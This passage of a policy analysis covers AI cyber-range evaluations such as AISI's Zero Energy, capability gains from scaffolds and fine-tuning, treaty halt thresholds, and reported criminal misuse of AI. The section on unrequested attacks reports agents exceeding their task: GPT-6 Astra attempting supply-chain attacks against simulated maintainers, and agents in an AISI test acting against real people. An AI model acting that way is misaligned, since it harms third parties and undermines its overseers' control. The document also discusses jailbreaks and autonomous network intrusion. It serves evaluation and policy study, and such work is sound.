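| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The 6 of 10 came from a newer version of the same model. The increase could be luck, since more than a third of the time two equally good versions would differ by at least that much. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was weak evidence about whether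 it could attack industrial equipment. For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's original count of 2, and AISI later reported 3.

Scoring by steps gave some warning, as it did on ExploitBench. Models completed about a third of the attack in November 2025 and half in February 2026, and one model completed all of it in April.

### What a larger budget buys

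Each tenfold increase in tokens adds a roughly constant number of steps, and AISI had found no point where this stopped. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. Using more tokens takes money but no skill from the operator. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models completed fewer steps.

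If Opus 4.6 had kept gaining six steps for every tenfold increase in budget, it would have averaged all 32 steps with about 400 times the budget, or a little over $30,000 per run. The trend might well break down before then, because some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. But an intelligence service could easily spend that much on one valuable target, so a result of 0 of 10 at $85 a run does not show what a state could do with the same model.

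Any trigger based on a range therefore has to specify a token budget, as Anterola and colleagues point out. They would fix it at 100 million tokens, which makes models comparable but only tests low-budget attacks.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI also tracks progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months as of November 2025. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, a rate at which the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year.

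Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a model would have needed about 23 months to reach eight hours from there. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This gap is partly because Sonnet 4.5 was not the most capable model at hacking when it was released, but most of it remains unexplained. AISI could not tell whether the two newer models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

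Time horizons would make a poor halt threshold. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The trend is mainly useful for warning governments how little time they may have, and even for that it predicted slower progress than occurred.

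### More networks, and worse results

Success on one range may not carry over to another. *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a Fudan University project (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), has eight ranges with 156 machines in total, most of them decoys. In the tests of movement through a network, the AI gets the address of one entry point and has to take over as much as it can within 500 steps and two hours. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, completed only 31.7% of the tasks, or 46.3% with hints about the network's layout and weaknesses. In a separate test of breaking into web applications from outside, it found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws, or 33.0% with hints.

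These figures are hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5 finishing The Last Ones in up to 3 of 10 runs, but the two-hour limit is strict and the decoys waste time. Results also varied a lot between runs. In one attempt GPT-5.5 failed to break into a server with a standard hacking tool, but in another it wrote its own exploit and succeeded. The models also made poor use of what they found. After taking over a company wiki, they didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have led to the next machine.

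Some of the Fudan ranges include antivirus software, fake servers that raise an alarm when accessed, and an AI agent that plays a defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour. When the antivirus software deleted a model's malicious file, the model could alter the file and get back in. But models repeatedly set off the fake servers' alarms and left warnings in the logs. These results, which do not cover Astra, are some of the best published evidence on stealth. They suggest that the models of spring 2026 would have struggled against an alert security team.

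### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company with separate Windows networks for offices, administrators and research. The range follows many recommended defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately include a way through. The model has to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can often use in place of the password.

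AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours, respectively, and costs of $168 and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

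Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The success rate rose from zero with Sol to 100% with Astra, so a treaty that counted only completions of Zero Energy would have given no warning. Astra also outperformed Sol outside this range, solving 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems compared with Sol's 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

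The test had an important flaw, a misconfigured router that let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise". The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that the models can take over a well-built network from within, but they don't show whether the models can break in from outside. OpenAI's agents did both when they broke into Hugging Face.

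### First completion as a trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model's first full completion of The Last Ones should trigger extra safeguards. States could use the same rule for a halt. Evaluators would fix the number of runs in advance and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the model's true completion rate. The rule would take effect when the lower end of the interval is above zero. The procedure is meant to keep the decision from depending on one lucky run.

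The interval they use, called Clopper–Pearson, contains every true rate that the result does not make implausible. The upper end is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time. For no completions in 10 runs:

**(1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.31**

A model that never finishes in 10 runs could therefore have a true success rate of up to 31%. The lower end is the rate at which a result this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one completion in n runs:

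**1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975<sup>1/n</sup>**

This is above zero for any number of runs. It is 0.25% for one completion in 10 runs and 0.0025% for one in 1,000.

| Completions | Example | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | None | 0.25% to 45% |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5, first report | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview, first report | 7% to 65% |
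| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |

The statistical condition is equivalent to requiring the model to complete the range at least once, because a single completion proves that its success rate is above zero. The decision can therefore still depend on one lucky run.

The number of runs matters much more. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in 10 runs, but a 98% chance in 72 runs. A government that wanted to avoid a halt would argue for few runs when negotiating the treaty, which would weaken the rule without making it look less strict.

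States could instead require the lower end of the interval to be above 10%. With 10 runs, this takes at least four completions. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview would have met this requirement, but the newer version would. This rule protects against a lucky run, but it would miss some dangerous models. A model that succeeds half the time would fall short in about one test out of six.

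For a halt, it would be better to require the developer to show that the model's completion rate is below some level. Showing that it is below 5% would take 72 runs with no completions. These would cost about $6,000 at $85 a run, or about $31,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail this test about half the time, which is strict, but an attacker with such a model could try a hundred networks.

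Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no rule partly because any particular percentage is easier to dispute. They are right that a completion is a clear event, since two governments could examine the same log and agree that the attack reached its end. Choosing the range is harder. The Last Ones is weakly defended, so a halt at its first completion would come at about the same point as a halt for novice uplift. That halt would have begun in April 2026. If Zero Energy were the test, the halt would have begun about five months later, with Astra.

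### Attacks that nobody requested

Evaluators tell the model to attack when they test it on a range, but AISI also ran a simulation to see whether Astra would attack systems outside its task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes attempts against simulated developers of free software. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that others will install, as in NotPetya. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

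The increase could mean that Astra is more willing to attack or that it is better at completing the attacks it starts, and the two percentages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Socket also reports a simulation of ordinary work in which Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If Astra misbehaves less often in general, greater skill may explain much of the increase, although the settings differ too much to be sure.

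The supply-chain rate is a reason to take a completed range more seriously, because a model that can take over a network and sometimes does so unasked is dangerous even if no criminal gets hold of it. The rate would not work as a halt threshold, because a developer could train the model to attack less often without reducing its ability to attack.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of them around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which makes a test safer but less realistic,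 since real attackers can look things up and email employees.

### What ranges leave out

The most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy had automatic protection software on its machines, but no people or AI to detect and remove an intruder. AISI also did not penalise the models for setting off alarms. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

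As a rough illustration, suppose a security team has a 5% chance of catching the intruder in each hour. GPT-6 Astra, at its median of 42.6 hours, would then get through about 11% of the time instead of always. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 15.4 hours, would get through 45% of the time, and an attack as quick as its fastest run would do so 76% of the time. The 5% is invented, and the real chance would be lower for a careful intruder than for a noisy one. But a model that improves only in speed still becomes harder to stop, and a range without defenders cannot measure that.

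Other omissions make Zero Energy easier to attack than a real network. AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no careless employees or forgotten old computers, which makes it harder to attack, and Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

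The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. This is true of the models' skill inside an undefended network, but they might do worse against a defended one.

A range that tested the autonomous threshold properly would start the model outside the network, keep every machine fully updated, and have a professional security team on duty without telling it when the attack would come. Being caught would end the run. The objective should be a harmful act, such as stopping the pumps, rather than obtaining one password. States would need several such networks, because the Fudan results show how much a score depends on the network. They would also have to change them regularly. Anyone can download AgentCyberRange, so every government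 can run it, but developers can also train on it.

Chinese researchers have also begun to build defences into their tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory argue in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that a test of autonomous attack should include defensive countermeasures. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test attacks that start inside the network separately from those that start outside it. A 15-hour attack needs several shifts of defenders, so adding people is much more expensive than adding software, particularly if a treaty requires 72 runs. States might have to accept fewer runs against a staffed network, and so wider confidence intervals. They would also have to build the network well before they needed it, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and reported the first successes on it three months after GPT-6 Astra's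 release.

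## How much capability can be added after training stops

AISI's warning that its results are a lower bound applies to any test of a finished model, because an attacker can give the model better prompts, better tools or a larger budget without training a new one. Several groups have measured the effect of such changes while keeping a trained model fixed or training it only slightly further. On hacking tasks, the gains range from almost nothing to a twelvefold rise in the number of networks a model could break into. Existing models could therefore keep becoming more dangerous after a halt in training.

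### Ways to improve a finished model

The easiest improvement is a better prompt, such as one that includes a solved example. People can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to plan. Several agents can divide up a job or share what they find. An attacker can let the model try many times and keep the attempt that works, which suits hacking because a successful break-in is usually obvious. People can also fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on examples of the task. This changes the model's weights but takes far less computing power than the original training.

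Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from techniques applied after training. This is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. On one set of maths problems, a small model wrote 100 answers to each question and a fine-tuned checker picked the best. Together they outscored a model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques had gains of more than five, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

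These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, had little confidence in any single estimate, and noted that researchers may choose tests on which their techniques do well. Most of the tests covered mathematics, programming and answering questions. Developers have since made some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, part of ordinary training, so an attacker can no longer gain by adding them.

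### What $36 adds on hacking challenges

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a model's hacking ability with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, on 36 challenges from a hacking contest for high school students. With a basic scaffold and one attempt per challenge, the model solved 58%. Without supplying any hacking expertise, the researchers then tried more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, fine-tuning on its own successes, and scaffolds that it redesigned itself. The best result was at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Rewriting the prompts helped most.

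Part of this gain comes from repeated attempts, because the baseline allowed only one. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can realistically keep trying, but on a live network a failed login may lock the account or alert the defenders. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains where an attacker gets only one chance. Improvements after training that take little compute are therefore likely to affect expert-level discovery, which people can do offline, more than autonomous attacks on monitored targets.

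### A scaffold for attacking networks

The largest gain comes from Incalmo, a scaffold built at Carnegie Mellon University with a researcher from Anthropic. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Claude Sonnet 4, working from a command line with a prompt that an expert had helped write, reached an important machine or file in 3 of the networks, with five tries at each. With Incalmo, the same model succeeded in 37. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

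Incalmo lets the model choose among a few high-level tasks, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, and passes each one to a specialised program. It also keeps track of the network and the passwords found so far, so the model has less to remember. Using Incalmo mattered more than model size. On ten of the networks, small models with Incalmo succeeded in nine, while larger models without it succeeded in two.

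It is debatable whether the capability added by a scaffold like Incalmo counts as the model's own. Incalmo's programs already contained exploits for known flaws. When Singer and colleagues replaced all those programs with agents running an older model, Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the tools were built with the test scenarios in mind, and that the networks had no active defences. But an attacker would use the model and the scaffold together, and Incalmo's code is public, so a halt threshold should cover the combination.

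Teams of agents have produced smaller gains. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes tests of one model, alias2-mini, on 33 Cybench challenges. The best of four scaffolds solved 15, the four solved 17 between them, and a system in which they shared their findings solved 19. The gain of four challenges over the best single scaffold could easily be luck.

### Light further training

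In some studies, fine-tuning has greatly improved a model's hacking ability. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 72.7% of the tasks in AutoPenBench, a test of breaking into systems, after fine-tuning on 1,000 written walkthroughs of practice attacks. That was more than double the original model's score. In another study, training a smaller model to plan attacks raised the number of subtasks completed by 47.5% on average across three scaffolds.

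OpenAI found almost no gain with a much larger budget. Before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how much an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing could improve the model's hacking ability (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it on 264 hacking challenges using OpenAI's best methods. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it completed none of five simulated networks without hints. Other techniques added at most four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and the hacking training did not fix these problems.

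OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had reason to welcome this result. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their scaffold was simple and that their training data contained no real zero-days. But the findings are compatible if the gain depends on how much capability the developer has already drawn out of a model. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which probably left less to add. A state that wants to avoid a halt could therefore cheat by leaving that work undone until after the official test.

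Small teams can also do this kind of training. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) reports that seven people trained an open-weight model to score 63% on CyberGym, about three times the best score when the test came out in June 2025. The score reflects both the starting model's abilities and whatever their training added.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

On programming tasks, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores and finds that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. The stronger Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that spread may come from the difference between the two models. Their high scores also left less room for improvement.

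There is less sign of this on harder tasks. In January, Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) discussed Anthropic's hacking tests, which included a simulation of the 2017 Equifax breach. Sonnet 3.5 could complete the attack only with Incalmo. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 completed it with ordinary tools in two of five trials, but could make no meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks tested. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better on ten general, non-hacking scenarios in Anthropic's scaffold than in the testers'. Larger token budgets also still helped on AISI's networks.

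Stronger models apparently don't need a scaffold on easier tasks but still benefit from one at the edge of their abilities, where a halt threshold would be set. None of these scaffold studies tested a model as capable as Astra, so they are weak evidence about how much capability a scaffold could still add to it.

Scaffolds also affect some kinds of threshold more than others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold left the ranking of models stable but made their absolute scores harder to predict. A treaty that halts training at a fixed score depends on those absolute scores.

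### What a training halt leaves unfrozen

If a treaty had set its threshold at breaking into half of the Incalmo networks, Sonnet 4 would have been far below it with an ordinary prompt and far above it with Incalmo, with the same weights. If a scaffold like this appears six months after a model is tested and found to be below the threshold, developers will have had that time to train a successor, and the halt will come one model generation late.

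A halt would slow the growth of attack ability but not stop it, even if the halt began on time. Companies that could no longer train larger models would have spare chips and researchers, and many would probably turn to scaffolds and fine-tuning. Improvement after a halt might therefore be faster than the studies suggest. The original model does seem to set some limit, since gpt-oss still scored below OpenAI's o3 after its extra training.

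### Setting a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, meaning that precautions begin at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. A treaty could calculate the buffer from a measured gain. Suppose states consider a model dangerous if attackers could get it to solve 50% of an agreed set of hacking tasks, and evaluators test it with one attempt and a basic scaffold, as in Wei and colleagues' baseline. If attackers can then raise the score by 40%:

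**trigger = dangerous level ÷ expected gain = 50% ÷ 1.4 ≈ 36%**

A model that scored 40% on the official test would start a halt, because cheap improvements could take it to 56%.

This calculation assumes that every model gains in the same proportion, which cannot be true at high scores, since a model at 80% would rise to 112%. Another method multiplies the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by the same factor for every model. Going from 58% to 81% raises the odds from about 1.4 to 4.3, a factor of 3.1. The same factor would take a model from 24% to 50%, so the trigger would be 24%. The table applies both methods to the other gains, as if each test were the one in the treaty.

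| Change | Score before | Score after | Trigger by ratio | Trigger by odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four scaffolds sharing findings | 45.5% | 57.6% | 39% | 38% |
| Prompts and retries for under $36 | 58% | 81% | 36% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on walkthroughs | Below 36.4% | 72.7% | Below 25% | Below 18% |
| Incalmo | 7.5% | 92.5% | 4% | Below 1% |

If the four points that OpenAI gained on gpt-oss were the most anyone could add, the trigger would be 46%. If the most were Incalmo's gain, training would stop as soon as a model could complete even a few tasks. States that want to keep training would cite OpenAI's figure, and their rivals would cite Incalmo's. A large margin would halt many models that would never become dangerous.

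A margin also works only on tests where scores rise gradually, which they did not on Zero Energy.

### Better tests and repeated tests

The margin can be smaller if the official test already includes the best known tools, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Wei and colleagues would have evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. If the score never levels off, as on AISI's networks, a treaty would have to set a testing budget instead, ideally one that matches what an intelligence service would spend on an important target.

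Such tests need skilled engineers as well as computing power, and the best attack tools may belong to intelligence services that won't share them. For open-weight models, the test should also include fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company made deliberately harmful versions of the model before release and concluded that they did not reach its High level. Each test of this kind creates a model that may be more dangerous than the original, and the developer then has to guard it. Foreign inspectors could not repeat the test without the weights.

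States could also retest released models as tools improve. If scores rose steadily by 40% a year, a test every six months would need to allow for a gain of only about 18%, and the trigger in the worked example could rise from 36% to 42%. The computing for these tests costs little, but the number of models and adapted versions to test would grow every year. Retesting helps only if somebody can act on the result. Nobody can recall open weights, so the margin for those models has to last as long as people use them.

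### Whether post-training counts as training

Davidson and colleagues point out that a limit on large training runs would miss cheap improvements. The type of processor Wei and colleagues used performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so their eight-hour, $36 run used about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. This is about 35,000 times less than 10<sup>24</sup>, the level above which the draft treaty would ban training. At the same price per FLOP, $1 million would buy at most 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under the limit. A separate limit for post-training, at perhaps 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would cover the million-dollar run but not the $36 one.

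States could instead add the computing power used in any later training to the original model's total. Wei and colleagues mention a precedent in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have regulated models fine-tuned with up to a specified amount of computing power as derivatives of the original. Adding later training to the total would stop developers from splitting a large run into many small ones. But if the original model was already over the limit, a small firm that fine-tuned it to sort invoices would also break the treaty.

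Counting post-training as training is most useful for frontier developers' large reinforcement learning runs, like those OpenAI paused in August 2026, which need many chips and can greatly improve a model. If a treaty did not count these runs, a company could stop training at the limit and then keep improving the same model with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also alternates between running the model and adjusting its weights, so an inspector who saw only busy chips might mistake it for ordinary customer use.

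## Reports of criminals and unskilled attackers using AI

Attackers have begun adding scaffolds to AI models that anyone can pay to use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations that used PentAGI, a free program that takes a model through the stages of an attack, or similar tools. Such cases are the best evidence that AI helps unskilled people carry out real attacks, and they show that one person can now do work that used to take a team. But most of the attackers with many victims already had some skill, and crime statistics do not show how often AI helps unskilled attackers.

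### Two campaigns and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The tool scanned thousands of remote-login systems for weaknesses, broke into networks, collected passwords and chose which files to copy. It then analysed the victims' stolen financial records to set ransom demands, usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

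Jackson and colleagues describe this attacker as having limited technical skills, which would make the case a clear example of AI helping a novice. But Anthropic called the operation sophisticated, and the attacker had given Claude Code a file of preferred attack methods, which a beginner is unlikely to have.

A better example is a ransomware seller in Britain who, from at least January 2025, advertised programs on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The programs encrypted files and could evade some security software. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption or the evasive parts without Claude, but it reported no victims. The same report covers North Korean workers who apparently couldn't write basic code but used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at Western companies. Their case is strong evidence that AI can substitute for skill, but they had to get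 past job interviews, not network defences.

In a striking case from 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. Claude helped write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four victims. The activist also built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a low-level activist into something like a state hacking team, but does not establish what the activist could have done without AI.

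Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group already known for large data thefts. In one intrusion, they used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in 34 hours.

| Case | Evidence about the attackers' skill | Reported harm |
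|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Had their own attack methods | Stolen data, ransom demands of up to about $500,000 |
| Ransomware seller | Apparently dependent on AI | No victims reported |
| North Korean workers | Apparently dependent on AI | Wages earned under false identities |
| French-speaking activist | Unclear | At least 14 organisations breached |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Linked to an established criminal group | Over a terabyte stolen from one company alone |

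The only attacker in the table who clearly lacked skill had no known victims. The attackers with many victims either were skilled or left too little evidence to judge their skill.

### What OpenAI and Google have seen

OpenAI has reported less dramatic misuse. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam and propaganda networks as well as hacking ones, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI saw no evidence of its models giving attackers novel offensive abilities. The malware developer in OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) already understood the inner workings of Windows. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the users building password stealers and remote-control programs appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Most of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*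 (2026) are scams or covert influence campaigns.

Google can see more, because it also investigates break-ins for victims. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The following May, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed criminals had developed with AI. It bypassed the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, on a popular tool for managing computer systems, but the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attacks.

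Google inferred the use of AI from textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score in the code. A more careful criminal would have deleted these signs. Google also described those involved as prominent criminals, so the case is better evidence that AI helps professionals than that it helps novices.

### Criminal chatbots and open-weight models

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found 97,895 discussions related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 in a Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums. The team studied about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. Programmers said that AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary software tasks. Beginners got little from it and still relied on ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. AI had made the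 most difference to fraud that was already highly automated, such as running fake social media accounts.

Criminal chatbots seem to have been mostly marketing. Sellers advertised products such as WormGPT as versions of ChatGPT that would help with anything illegal. Many forum members asked for free access, but hardly any described using the tools successfully. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model. Interest faded after early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards of mainstream models. By late 2024, a jailbreak usually worked for a few days or a week before the company blocked it.

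Jailbreaks for downloaded open-weight models keep working, but forum members found these models slower and much worse. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards slow beginners down. This is some evidence for the assumption in the risk models that filters reduce harm from novices without a halt in training.

The finding may already be out of date for open-weight models. Models such as GLM 5.3 have since become much better at writing exploits, and no company can see what people do with a copy on their own computers. Criminals were still working hard to steal access to Claude in 2026, which suggests that free models were not good enough for them, although stolen access also saves them from paying for computing. The activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen access. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

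*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark web forum Dread, supports the view that AI mostly helps with preparation. It found more than 1,000 mentions of AI, but only eight were in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money. People preparing tools and methods routinely discussed AI.

Forum evidence is biased, since people who have found a profitable method have reason to keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI worked, there would be more boasting, because sellers would gain status and customers by proving it. Their study also leaves out state hackers and major organised crime groups. Its main sample ends just before spring 2026, when RAND's agents solved challenges that people using chatbots had failed.

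### Who gets caught, and who gets counted

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

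The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Most accounts used AI to prepare, with 69% developing tools, mainly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. This weak correlation is better evidence of novice uplift than the rising share, because it means less skilled people were using AI for activity nearly as worrying as that of skilled attackers.

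Better detection could also explain much of the rise. Suppose 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year, and Anthropic always caught half of the low-risk ones. If it caught 25% of the higher-risk group at first and 64% later, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56%, even though the attackers had not changed. That would be a large improvement in detection, but Anthropic announced in August 2025, shortly before the second half began, that it was building a detector for attacks like the one on the 17 organisations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which are not a random sample.

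Companies miss many attackers. Those who use stolen keys, as the activist did, are hard to spot because their requests are mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers sometimes use several companies' models in one operation, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part. The reported number of cases is therefore probably too low. The published cases are also more alarming than average, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones.

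Jackson and colleagues cite warnings from the FBI, Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency that criminals use AI for malware, fraud and research into vulnerabilities, but these warnings don't measure how common such use is. The broadcaster CNA reported in November 2026 that a White House task force was still discussing how to encourage companies in critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. It added that AI companies had often disclosed break-ins by their own agents weeks or months late.

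### Whether crime totals have moved

If AI were helping large numbers of unskilled people attack, ransomware and reported losses should rise, and attackers should exploit newly published flaws sooner. But ransom payments and reported losses moved in opposite directions from 2023 to 2024. Chainalysis counted $1.25 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and $813 million in 2024, as more victims refused to pay and police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest gangs. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third over the same period, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. Most of those losses came from fraud, which the forum research suggests AI helps with. But reported losses had also grown by about half in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November of that year.

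These totals predate capable agents, so at most they show that chatbots did not cause a wave of ransomware. Even a large effect would be hard to detect. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would raise annual losses by about 14%. The FBI's total rose by more than twice that percentage in a single year, and nobody can fully separate the causes.

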